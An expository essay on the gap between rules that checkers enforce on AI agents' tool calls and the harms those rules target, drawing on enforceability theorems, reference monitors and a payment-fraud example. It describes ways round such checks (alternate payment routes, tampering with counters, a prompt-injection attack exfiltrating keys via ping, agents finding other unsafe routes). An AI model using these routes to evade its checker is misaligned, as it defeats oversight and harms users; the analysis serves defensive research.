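# The semantic gap between fixed invariants over observables and the harms they are meant to prevent

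## What a fixed check reads and what it is meant to prevent

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to act, for example by sending messages, moving money, editing files or running commands. Many of these actions are irreversible, so developers often place a much simpler program, called a *checker*, between the model and its tools. The checker reads each action the model proposes and allows or blocks it by a rule fixed in advance. Security engineers also call checkers guardrails, gates or reference monitors. Checkers are attractive because they work the same way whether the model is honest, confused or under an attacker's influence.

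*Observables* are whatever a checker can read when it makes its decision, such as the name and arguments of the proposed action, output text, a sensor value, or its own record of earlier actions. They vary between checkers. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are small Python conditions on a tool's arguments and the state of a database. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reads more: messages, tool calls, tool results, and a record of where each piece of data came from.

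People write the rule to prevent a *harm*, such as a stranger learning a patient's diagnosis or a customer losing her savings. A harm is a fact about people and the world, but the rule can mention only observables. The *semantic gap* is the difference between what the rule requires of the observables and what the people who wrote it want to be true of the world.

### An assistant with two tools

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the example of an assistant that acts for a user through two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`, under three rules. It must never email private information to a recipient who is not on an approved list. Its total transfers to any one payee in a day must not exceed a fixed cap. It must send nothing after the user revokes its access.

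Suppose the cap is 500 dollars. The checker keeps a running total for each payee and each day. When the assistant proposes a transfer, the checker adds the amount to that payee's total for the day. If the sum is at most 500, the checker allows the transfer and stores the new total. Otherwise, it blocks the transfer and leaves the total unchanged. In symbols close to Ray's, the test is spent(k, w) + v ≤ c, where k is the payee, w the day, v the amount and c the cap. A condition on observables that must hold at every step, like this one, is an *invariant*.

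A *history* is everything that happens in the world during and after a run, including who owns the payee's account and what happens to the money. A *trace* is the part of a history that the checker can read, arranged as a sequence, such as a transfer of a certain amount to a certain account on Monday and another on Tuesday.

The cap and the revocation rule are both *safety properties*, a technical term that does not imply that they prevent harm. A rule on traces is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. Formally, let P be the set of endless traces that obey the rule. For every endless trace x outside P, there is a number n such that no continuation of the first n steps of x lies in P. For example, once Tuesday's total for a payee has reached 501 dollars, nothing the assistant does later can undo the breach.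 Ray's example of a rule that is not a safety property is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, since a missing confirmation may still arrive later. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring execution. According to the summary in Basin (2012), such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties on traces.

*Enforcing* an invariant means blocking whatever the written invariant forbids. For the cap and the revocation rule, this is bookkeeping. The privacy rule is harder to enforce because "contains private information" is a *semantic predicate*, a condition whose truth depends on meaning or context. A developer can replace the predicate with a crude stand-in, such as a search for digits in the format of an identity number. Alternatively, the checker can use a *judge*, a fallible classifier, usually a language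 model, that estimates whether the predicate holds. Both methods will sometimes let a harmful action through (a *miss*) and sometimes block a harmless one (a *false block*).

### Every payment under the cap

The cap has the same trouble as the privacy rule, even though its arithmetic is sound. Suppose the user has hired a roofer, who wants 1,900 dollars before starting work. An email arrives with his bank details, and the user tells the assistant to pay in instalments. From Monday to Thursday, the assistant transfers 475 dollars a day to the account in the email. The checker enforces its rule correctly, since each day's total for that payee is 475 dollars, which is within the cap.

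In one case, the account belongs to the roofer and the user gets a roof. In another, a thief has broken into the roofer's mailbox and put his own account number in the email, and the user loses 1,900 dollars. The trace is identical in both cases. Because a fixed rule always gives the same verdict for the same trace, the checker allows the payments in both.

An invariant *covers* a harm if no history that keeps the invariant contains the harm. The history with the thief keeps the cap and contains a fraud, so the cap does not cover fraud. Whether another invariant on the same observables could cover fraud depends on which histories share a trace. The cap is still useful because it covers a narrower harm, in which more than 500 dollars goes to one account in one day through the transfer tool. It also stretches the theft over four days, during which the real roofer may call to ask about his payment.

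Even modest claims about the cap depend on facts outside the trace. For the cap to limit what a thief can take in a day, the thief must hold only one account, since a second account comes with a second cap. The assistant must also have no other way of spending, such as emailing a shop that bills the user afterwards. Conditions like these, under which keeping the invariant prevents the harm, are *linking assumptions*. Ray builds one into the rule by requiring that a trusted clock determine the day. The revocation rule assumes that the mail server doesn't hold messages for later delivery. If it does, an email that the assistant handed over before the revocation may still go out afterwards, and the trace will contain no violation.

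Software engineers drew this division well before agents became a concern. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, the part of the world outside the machine. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment. Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, goes further and calls the environment "the only thing" that matters for requirements. In these terms, an invariant is a specification, the absence of the harm is the requirement, and the linking assumptions are needed to infer the second from the first.

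The gap is easy to overlook because the same word often appears in both the rule and the description of the harm. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page that collects Zave and Jackson's definitions, defines a *designation* as an informal description of what a formal term refers to in the environment. In the cap rule, "payee" refers to an account number, but the user means the roofer, and nothing in the checker tests whether the account is the roofer's.

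Real systems have failed in this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The product asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it let `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer responds, run without approval. An attacker hid instructions in a code file. The agent followed them, read secret keys from a configuration file, and used `ping` so that the routine address lookup sent the keys to the attacker's server. The approval list worked as written, but it depended on the false assumption that `ping` could not send out sensitive data. The paper acknowledges that its own proposal, strict enforcement outside the model, has the same limit, because enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people intended.

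### Where the phrase comes from

In computer security, the term "semantic gap" was first used about virtual machines. A hypervisor is a program that runs virtual machines, each with its own operating system, called the guest. A monitor inside the hypervisor is well protected from malicious software in the guest, and engineers have used such monitors to watch for intrusions, a practice known as virtual-machine introspection. But according to *SoK*, a 2014 survey by Jain, Baig and colleagues, the policies people want concern files and processes, while the hypervisor reads memory contents and processor registers. Even to list the running programs, it must find the guest's process records in memory and reconstruct them from raw bytes.

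Malware can exploit the reconstruction. According to the survey, Linux tracks processes in a linked list, used for listing them, and a tree, used for scheduling them. A rootkit, a kind of malware that conceals itself, can remove its process from the list but leave it in the tree, so the process keeps running. A monitor that reads the list detects nothing wrong, and an invariant such as "only known programs appear in the process list" still holds.

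Jain and colleagues complained that researchers were using the term "semantic gap" for two different problems. The weak semantic gap is the engineering problem of building tools that turn bytes into processes and files. This work is tedious because a new Linux kernel appears every two or three months and may rearrange its data, but they considered the problem largely solved. The strong semantic gap is the problem of drawing reliable conclusions when the guest operating system may itself be hostile, and they knew of no solution to it. Existing tools relied on the guest being benign, though often the reason for monitoring it was that it might not be. Some also relied on the guest behaving under observation as it had during the tool's training, and others on an attack lasting long enough for a periodic scan to catch it. An adversary can choose which of these linking assumptions to break.

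The assistant has both problems on a small scale. Splitting a tool call into payee, amount and day is a weak-gap task that any programmer can finish in an afternoon. Better parsing doesn't help with the other problem, which is that the account number in the roofer's email came from a thief.

The same gap appears in intrusion detection. In 1987 Dorothy Denning proposed that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves abnormal use of it, so a program could detect attacks by looking for abnormal patterns. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) questioned whether this premise holds on modern networks, where malicious traffic can look ordinary and innocent traffic can look odd. A program can establish that traffic is anomalous, because that only means it departs too far from a measured baseline, perhaps by two standard deviations. But whether the traffic is malicious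 depends on the site. Peer-to-peer file sharing may count as hostile on a military network and normal on a university one. In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson used the phrase "semantic gap" for the difference between finding that an activity is unusual and concluding that it is hostile.

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied the phrase "semantic gap" to AI agents. They used it for the gap between an agent's intent, as it appears in the text passing to and from the language model, and its system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection. In their hypothetical example, an agent assigned to refactor code reads a web page with hidden instructions while searching for documentation, and ends up inserting a backdoor. A monitor at the application level records a successful "execute script" call, and one at the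 system level records a shell writing to a file. Legitimate work could produce the same records. The AgentSight tool therefore captures both the text and the system calls, matches them, and sends the result to a second language model for analysis.

Matching intent to action would not have protected the roofer's client. The instruction was to pay the account in the email and the tool call did that, so even a complete record of both would show that they matched. AgentSight addresses agents that stray from their task, which is a real and common problem, but this harm came from a fact that was in neither the instruction nor the tool call.

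Other recent papers define the gap differently. *ActPlane* (2026) places it between a policy written in loose natural language and the concrete system actions on which enforcement must operate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's general permission to call an interface from authorization for one particular call, for one task, on behalf of one user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that people express a policy at a different level of abstraction from the one where a machine can enforce it. In all three, the policy concerns a different kind of fact from the kind the mechanism reads.

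### A missing fact, an impossible computation, an open question

Discussions of the gap tend to run together three obstacles that call for different responses.

Often the observables do not include the fact that determines whether an action is harmful. For example, the arguments of `transfer(to, amount)` do not show who opened the account. Neither more computing power nor a subtler rule over the same arguments can supply that fact. Someone has to add another input, such as a bank's confirmation of the account holder's name, or rely on an assumption.

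A checker can also have every relevant fact and still be unable to compute the answer. Suppose an email contains a program, and the rule forbids any program that would ever print the user's card number when run. The program's text determines whether it breaks the rule, but no algorithm can decide this correctly for all programs. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider classified enforceable policies with such limits in mind.

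In other cases, people have not decided what they want to forbid. For example, an assistant might send a user's home address to a florist who is not on the approved list, when the users and the company have not agreed whether the address is private in that situation. Even a checker with unlimited time and access to the world could not settle the question for them. Gates and Taylor's example of peer-to-peer traffic has the same problem until a site adopts a policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context and lie beyond what formal policy languages can express. This observation mixes two difficulties, because the context includes both facts the checker lacks and decisions nobody has made, and better instruments would supply only the facts.

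ActPlane gives some indication of how much depends on context. It surveyed the instruction files that developers of 64 popular software projects wrote for their coding agents, and reports that 64% of statements are policies, 83% involve system actions, and 74% depend on context that cannot be defined statically in advance. Some of that context becomes readable once a task is under way, so the 74% figure is better evidence that rules written beforehand are insufficient than that the deciding fact can never be read. The figure also concerns programmers' instructions, which are mostly not about harm.

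The semantic gap is mainly about the missing fact. The roofer's case shows this without either of the other obstacles, since nobody disputes that the theft is a harm and the checker does its one addition and one comparison correctly. The checker lacks only the account owner's name.

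## Why a simple checker works on actions and outputs

Security engineers prefer checkers that do little more than compare and add, even though a checker with more understanding might have noticed something odd about the roofer's email. Their reasons go back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force about the reference monitor, the mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) lists three of Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor and audits defences for AI agents against them. The monitor must be non-bypassable, so that every relevant access goes through it; tamper-proof, so that the program it governs cannot modify it; and small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct.

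The payment cap can fail in several ways. If the assistant can also open the bank's website in a browser, it can pay without calling `transfer`. If it can write to the file that holds the running totals, it can reset them to zero. The code may also contain a mistake. Suppose the programmer forgot to reject negative amounts and the bank's software ignores them. A transfer of −400 dollars then passes the check and lowers the stored total by 400, so the assistant can send 400 dollars more than the cap allows. A reader can find that mistake in a twenty-line program but would probably miss it in a program of twenty thousand lines.

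*Ring-0 by Default* argues that only defences outside the model can be impossible to bypass or tamper with. If the assistant's instructions tell it to stay under 500 dollars a day, that limit holds only as long as the model complies.

Researchers usually assume these properties at the start. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the tools and the security policy but cannot bypass the monitor or change the policy. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) shows some of the work needed to support such an assumption. It presents a gate for agent software and proves that every execution has four stated properties if every operation with an outside effect waits for the gate to release it. It does not prove that every such operation waits. Developers arrange this by placing the gate at the one point where the software calls tools and by running a program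 that flags direct calls elsewhere. That program misses calls inside third-party code, so it only makes accidental bypass less likely. The proof was still useful because working on it exposed two bugs in the gate.

### What verification costs

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and is 200,000 lines long, about 27 lines of proof for each verified line. People wrote the proof by hand and a computer checked it. Design, documentation, implementation and verification together took about 25 person-years, some of which were spent on new research and tools.

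In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved that the kernel's C code follows an abstract specification of its behaviour. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes their later proof about the binary code, which removed the need to trust the compiler, and a proof that the kernel enforces access control. The seL4 website still recommends testing, partly because some code in the verified kernel is still assumed to be correct.

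The payment checker is hundreds of times smaller than seL4, so proving it correct is feasible. But a proof needs a formal statement of what the program should do. For the cap, the statement is that the transfers that take effect for each payee on each day add up to at most 500 dollars. Nobody has a comparable statement for "contains private information", so a program that decides whether an email contains any can't be proved correct. A developer who wants a verified checker will therefore tend to use conditions on amounts, addresses, strings and past actions.

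A proof, like enforcement, does not show that the rule captures what people intended, as Trustworthy Systems itself warns. Writing the rule down is also hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated natural language into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

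### What a gate can enforce

Ray asks which rules a checker of this kind can enforce. He models the checker as a *gate* that decides on each action before it takes effect. The gate reads the proposed action, the record of actions that have taken effect, and a fixed list of *predicate bits*. These are yes-or-no answers, supplied from outside, to questions such as whether an email contains private information. The gate's memory consists of a finite set of internal states, a limited number of stored values, and counters, including one for each key, such as a payee.

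Ray requires the gate to be *sound* and *transparent*. A gate is sound if the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the assistant proposes. It is transparent if it changes nothing when the whole sequence of proposals obeys the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a gate that blocked everything would count as a success.

His first theorem covers any rule that at least one trace satisfies. A deterministic gate can meet both demands exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory and the predicate bits are enough to recognise which finite beginnings of a trace have not yet broken the rule. He proves one half of this by constructing a gate that keeps track of the trace so far and blocks any action that would break the rule.

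The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some endless trace breaks it even though every finite beginning of that trace could still continue into an obedient one. Suppose the assistant proposes the actions of this trace one at a time. At each step, the gate has the same information as it would on an obedient trace, where transparency requires it to allow the action. It therefore allows every step, and the full trace takes effect. For example, if a rule says that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, the gate has to allow the payment because a confirmation may come. If none comes, the gate cannot reverse the payment. Ray shows that a gate that makes random choices does no better.

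The table follows the cap of 500 dollars through the gate. The key is a pair of payee and day.

| Proposed transfer | Key | Counter before | Test | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 475 to the roofer | roofer, Monday | 0 | 475 ≤ 500 | allow | 475 |
| 50 to the roofer | roofer, Monday | 475 | 525 > 500 | block | 475 |
| 50 to a florist | florist, Monday | 0 | 50 ≤ 500 | allow | 50 |
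| 475 to the roofer | roofer, Tuesday | 0 | 475 ≤ 500 | allow | 475 |

A new day makes a new key whose counter starts at zero, so the gate never has to reset or reduce a counter.

The gate enforces the privacy rule in the same way. If the predicate bit for private information is 1 and the recipient is not on the approved list, the gate blocks the email. The theorem assumes that the bit is correct. If the bit is wrong, the gate still enforces the rule exactly as written, but on a false premise, so Ray disclaims "universal semantic safety".

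A monitor can enforce more if it can hold actions back and release them later. For example, it could hold a payment until the confirmation arrives, then send both. How far this helps depends on the action. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) distinguishes actions that a monitor can both insert and block, only insert, only block, or only observe. The paper lists sending an email as an action that a monitor can only block. It also repeats an earlier objection by Ligatti and colleagues that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to actually send it.

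*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that holds effects in a staging area and checks them before they become final. It argues that a monitor that must release or refuse each effect immediately will either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. Whether an effect is authorised often depends on where data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that it cannot specify in advance. Holding the roofer's first instalment until Thursday would give the monitor a longer trace to check, but the trace would still not contain the account owner's name.

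### Whether a rule can ever fire

People can mistakenly write a rule that can never block anything, such as one that blocks a transfer when the day's total is both above 500 dollars and below 50. A useful tool would warn them about such rules. Ray proves that no tool can give the right warning for every rule once rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero.

The proof uses a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. One kind of instruction adds one to a counter and jumps to another instruction. A second kind checks whether a counter is zero. If it is, the machine jumps to one instruction; otherwise, it subtracts one from the counter and jumps to a different one. A third kind stops the machine. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it ever stops.

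Ray turns the machine into a rule. Each time the assistant performs an action called `tick`, the rule's memory is updated by one of the machine's instructions, and the rule forbids the tick that would reach the stop instruction. The rule can therefore block a tick if and only if the machine stops. No tool can determine for every rule whether it could ever block an action, because such a tool could also determine whether every machine stops, which is impossible. Enforcing the rule is still easy, because the gate only has to run one instruction at each tick and check whether it reaches the stop instruction.

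Caps and revocation avoid the difficulty because they require so little memory. The counters only go up, and the rule compares them only with constants. Once a total passes 500 dollars, its exact size doesn't matter, so an analyst can treat every larger total as 501 and consider only 502 values. Payees do not affect one another's counters, so examining a single payee is enough to find out whether any payee's total can exceed the cap. Revocation needs one yes-or-no value. The analyst therefore has a finite number of situations to search. Ray shows that the search needs memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the rule, although its running time may grow much faster.

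Small additions to a rule can take it outside this class. If refunds replenish a cap, the rule needs a counter that can go down. Ray's decidable class excludes such counters, although his impossibility proof needs more than one of them. Counters that only go up can also be as hard to check as the general case if the rule may compare them with each other. For example, comparing total payments with total refunds amounts to testing whether their difference, which can fall, has reached zero.

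### Reading the program instead of watching it

A gate checks each action when the assistant attempts it. If the assistant submits a script to be run, a developer might prefer to read the code first and decide then whether to allow it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks how much such a review can settle when the gatekeeper knows the rule, has the code and has unlimited time. He requires every verdict to rest on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a procedure is guaranteed to finish checking.

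If a script breaks the rule that it must never call `transfer`, the certificate is the number of steps it takes to reach the call, since anyone can run the script that far and check. No kind of certificate works for every compliant script. For any program M, one can write a script that runs M internally and calls `transfer` once M finishes. This script is compliant exactly when M runs forever, so a method that eventually confirmed every compliant script would also confirm every program that runs forever. Running M alongside that method would then always show whether M finishes, but Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. For rules that compare several runs, or that require every request to eventually get an answer, Pérez-Acle proves that neither violations nor compliance can be confirmed in general.

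Such scripts can be short and readable. One of his examples searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The script is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved. In his test, it passed every trial of up to a million steps.

However many rules it has, any sound rulebook, meaning one that never certifies a forbidden script, fails to certify some compliant script. Pérez-Acle constructs one that is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking program. The script searches for a certificate that the rulebook has issued for the script itself, and makes a forbidden transfer if it finds one. A sound rulebook can never issue that certificate, because the script would then make the transfer. The search therefore never ends, and the script remains compliant but uncertified.

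Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reaches a similar result for whole agents. An agent is corrigible, roughly, if it accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi imagines an agent that performs a forbidden act if a given program halts and otherwise idles. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so none can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever misbehave.

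A time limit makes the question answerable, because a gatekeeper can run a script in isolation for T steps and see whether it calls `transfer`. Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is right about every script can be much faster in the worst case. His counterexample is a script that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. It makes the transfer if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden", so the gatekeeper is wrong whenever it finishes early enough for the script to act within the T steps. On ordinary models of a computer, certainty therefore takes about T steps, up to a constant factor. Finite memory doesn't help much, because a script that uses m bits of memory can pass through 2^m different states before it repeats itself.

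Nayebi's positive result fits with this. He finds that a randomised algorithm can do the check in polynomial time if the horizon grows at most polynomially with the length of the description of the agent and its environment. Running the agent over a short horizon takes little computation. He compares such horizons to safety tests a few thousand tokens long, so the result offers little reassurance about an assistant that handles someone's money for years.

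### How often the obstacle appears

These theorems cover the worst case. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations to see how ordinary programs behave, generating 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden action early, with a median between the second and sixth step depending on program length. Among the 24-instruction programs, an eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the entire sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

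The results were very different for programs written against a particular gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle built the contrary script for each of eight gatekeepers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the script for the full limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that simulated half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, were wrong about their own contrary scripts at every limit.

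The obstacle thus comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones, at least among random sequences of instructions. But people and language models don't write random scripts. A script that pays the rent on the first of each month may do nothing for weeks and then call `transfer`, with no bad intent. Pérez-Acle says that a different population of programs would give different rates. The adversarial case matters most for an assistant that reads email from strangers, because a stranger may influence the script.

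The gate doesn't need to predict whether a script will ever call `transfer`, because any such call has to pass through the gate. This is partly why checkers sit at the tool call, where they can detect a call to `transfer` with a comparison as it happens.

### More capable systems

A more ambitious argument for simple checkers is that they will keep working as the systems they check become much more capable. The gate's verdict depends only on the proposed action, the gate's own record and the predicate bits, not on why the system proposed the action, how the system works or how clever it is. Ray's soundness condition therefore covers every possible sequence of proposals, including those that only a far more capable system would find. If every action passes through the gate and the system cannot alter the gate, the invariant will hold for future models without any change to the gate.

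*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) develops a formal version under the heading "safety against every agent". It combines complete mediation (every access passes through the check) with isolation (the agent has no other way to act). Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always correctly predicts whether a program will ever misbehave needs at least about as much memory as the programs it checks, so it has to grow with the system. By contrast, a program that adds up payments can stay the same size as the system grows.

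In this argument, capability is harmless only if the system has no way to act except through the gate. A more capable system may find a flaw in the isolation, persuade a person to act for it, or discover that a tool nobody thought to restrict can also move money. In each case the cap's arithmetic is still correct, but the assumption that every payment passes through the cap is false. *Stop Means Stop* relies on careful engineering for a well-meaning operator to make that assumption true, which is much weaker protection than a theorem that holds against a capable opponent.

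The guarantee also covers only the invariant. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* needs two further assumptions, and a correspondence between the record and the world, to extend its result from the recorded state to the world. It calls the question of when those assumptions hold central. Capability can widen the gap between satisfying the invariant and preventing harm, since a better planner can find more harmful courses of action that stay within the rule. Dantas and colleagues describe one study of agents carrying out transactions in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers want independent replication before anyone relies on the figures. The capability argument holds for the written rule, but it gives no reason to expect that the harm will stay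 prevented.

### Whether the checker must avoid meaning

Ray's theorem allows a simple checker to use rules about private information, as well as rules about amounts, addresses and the like, as long as something supplies a predicate bit. His gate handles that bit as easily as a number, but it cannot establish that the bit is true, so a person, an institution or a judge has to do so.

Suppose the rule allows a transfer only after the bank has sent a signed message confirming that the account belongs to the roofer. The checker can verify the signature and compare the names because both are observable. Pérez-Acle recommends rules of this kind, such as requiring a signed attestation before an action, because a finite record can show that a program has complied. The checker still relies on the bank to determine whether the account is really the roofer's, so any mistake by the bank carries over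 into the checker's decision.

A true answer can also go out of date. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent that checks a passport application and records that it is ready, and the applicant then edits a required field. The record is still true of the earlier draft, but it no longer justifies submitting the new one. The bank's message could cause the same error if a second email changed the account number and the rule checked only whether a confirmation existed. The paper's framework can check that evidence is current, but the developer has to supply the domain knowledge, the interpretation of messages and the policy.

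A developer could instead let a judge at the tool call decide alone. The judge could be as hard to bypass as any other gate, but it would make errors, and nobody could verify it as they can verify the cap, because there is no formal statement of the right answers. *Ring-0 by Default* adds that a monitor which is itself a model sits outside the agent but still reads the text of the action it judges. An attacker who can influence the body of an email can therefore also influence the judge.

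## When a harm can be read off what the checker observes

The roofer's client lost 1,900 dollars because the checker saw the same trace it would have seen without a thief, and a fixed rule must treat identical traces alike. The same reasoning gives an exact condition for when an invariant can prevent a harm, and the least that must be given up to prevent the harm when that condition fails.

### The condition

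Let W be the set of possible histories and H the set of harmful ones. Let o be the function that maps each history w to its *reading* o(w), which is what the checker reads. An invariant is a set I of allowed readings. For simplicity, suppose that each history contains one proposed payment and everything that would follow if it went through.

The invariant covers the harm when no history in H has a reading in I. It makes no false blocks when every history outside H has a reading in I. An invariant that does both exists exactly when no harmful history shares a reading with a harmless one. If a harmful and a harmless history share the reading r, covering the harm requires r to be outside I, but avoiding a false block requires r to be inside it. If no such pair exists, letting the set I consist of the readings of all harmless histories meets both conditions.

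When a harmful history and a harmless one produce the same reading, a designer who refuses to accept any miss still has a best choice. Let o(H) be the set of readings that at least one harmful history produces. The most permissive invariant that covers the harm allows every reading outside o(H) and none inside it, because allowing any reading in o(H) would let a harmful history through. This invariant also blocks every harmless history whose reading lies in o(H), including the payment to the honest roofer. A thief could have supplied any account number and asked for any amount, so if the checker reads only the arguments of `transfer`, every reading lies in o(H) and the most permissive invariant that covers fraud allows no payments.

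Alglave and Cousot prove a version of this result for agents that learn about the world through services, such as a tool that reads a passport application. Their guard accepts an observation only if every possible world that matches it passes the checks. It may give a reason for refusing only if that reason holds in every matching world. A payment checker could therefore report that it cannot rule out fraud, but not that fraud is taking place.

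They also ask how hard it is to choose which services to read. Suppose a designer has a table of possible worlds, the correct decision in each, and what each service would report there. Together, the chosen services must distinguish every world that calls for acceptance from every world that calls for refusal. Deciding whether some k services are enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every such table. This hardly matters for a payment assistant with a dozen possible inputs, because a computer can try all 4,096 combinations, but filling in the table is harder.

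The result is relative to W, which someone has to supply. Each linking assumption removes histories from W. If the designer assumes that nobody breaks into a tradesman's mailbox, W no longer includes the history with the thief, and the checker may be able to pay the roofer while still covering every harm that remains in W. The proof is then correct even though a thief can still take the money.

### Harms that are themselves actions

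The condition is easiest to meet when the harm is something the checker observes. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, study a monitor that reads each action of a running program and can stop it. If the policy is a list of forbidden actions and, as before, no action can bypass the monitor, then the monitor can be *exact*, meaning that it stops every forbidden action and nothing else. For example, if the harm is any call the assistant makes to `transfer` after the user revokes its access, detecting the harm doesn't require knowing who owns the account.

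The result changes when the violation is delivering a text. To stop the assistant from emailing a script that would delete the recipient's files, a monitor would have to predict what the script does, which the earlier proofs showed is impossible in general. A monitor on the recipient's computer can block the delete command itself, so whether a checker can observe the harm directly depends partly on where it runs.

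Amer and colleagues also prove that, if a language model can produce any finite string, an exact guard on its output exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a string violates the policy. In their model a policy is a set of strings, so whether a string is forbidden depends only on its text, and collisions cannot occur. A checker for a harm in the world may also lack the information that determines whether the harm is present.

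Errors can still be rare when the checker's observations determine whether an output is harmful but no algorithm can decide it in every case. A guard can list the permitted outputs within a finite set that makes up 99.9% of ordinary use, and block everything else. It misses no harmful outputs and blocks permitted ones less than 0.1% of the time, although for an undecidable policy no single method can produce such a list from every finite set. A list can't help when a harmful case and a harmless one look identical to the checker, because the same entry would need two answers. If harmful and harmless payments often share a reading, errors will be frequent under any rule.

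A low average error is also weak evidence that the guard will stop an attacker who picks the output. Suppose one use in a thousand comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden output past the guard half the time, and each success causes a loss of at least 10,000 dollars. The expected loss is then at least 5 dollars per use, whatever the guard's average error in ordinary use.

### Ten thousand payments

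An invented example shows how much one more observable can change. A company has records of 10,000 payments proposed by its customers' assistants, and its investigators have established that 100 were harmful. At first, the checker observes only whether a payment would take the payee's total for the day over a cap. Of the payments that would, 30 are harmful and 99 are harmless. Blocking only these payments would miss the other 70 harmful ones. Since there are harmful payments both over and under the cap, a checker that observes only this and must miss none has to block all 10,000.

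Now let the checker also read whether the payee is new, meaning that the user has never paid this account before.

| Reading | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the cap, new payee | 28 | 19 | 60% |
| Over the cap, known payee | 2 | 80 | 2% |
| Under the cap, new payee | 70 | 301 | 19% |
| Under the cap, known payee | 0 | 9,500 | 0% |

Payments to known payees under the cap are the only group that contains no harmful payments. A checker that allows only this group catches every harmful payment and blocks 400 of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about 4%. Without the extra yes-or-no fact, it would have to block all 9,900 to catch every harmful payment.

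A single harmful payment to a known payee under the cap would undo this, because all four readings would then lie in o(H) and a checker that must catch every harm would again have to block everything. The thief in the roofer's mailbox can cause such a payment. Suppose the checker stops Monday's instalment because the account is new, and the user, who believes the email, approves it by hand. Tuesday's payment of 475 dollars then goes to a known account and is under the cap, so it has the same reading as a routine payment to the user's gardener.

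Counting past payments cannot rule this out. If 9,500 independent payments include no harmful case, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,000 at the 95% confidence level. To claim coverage, the designer needs an argument about how the world works, for example that an account becomes known only after the bank has correctly confirmed who owns it.

### The best achievable trade-off

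Most designers will accept some misses in exchange for fewer false blocks. The best they can do is block readings in order of their share of harmful payments, starting with the largest.

| Readings blocked | Harmful payments missed | Harmless payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Over the cap and new | 72 | 19 |
| Every new payee | 2 | 320 |
| All except under the cap and known | 0 | 400 |
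| All | 0 | 9,900 |

Statisticians call the set of best trade-offs the *Neyman-Pearson frontier*. A reading's likelihood ratio is the fraction of harmful cases with that reading divided by the fraction of harmless cases with it. For a new payee over the cap, the ratio is 28/100 divided by 19/9,900, or about 146. It is about 23 for a new payee under the cap, 2.5 for a known payee over the cap, and zero for a known payee under it. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a checker that must keep misses within a given limit makes the fewest false blocks by blocking readings in descending order of this ratio until it meets the limit, deciding at random on the last reading if necessary.

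In this example, a small payment to a new payee is more suspicious than a large payment to a known one, but the cap allows the first and blocks the second. The cap misses 70 harmful payments and blocks 99 harmless ones. A checker that uses both the amount and whether the payee is new can block every payment to a new payee over the cap, and a random one in 35 of those under it. It also misses 70 harmful payments on average, but blocks only about 28 harmless ones.

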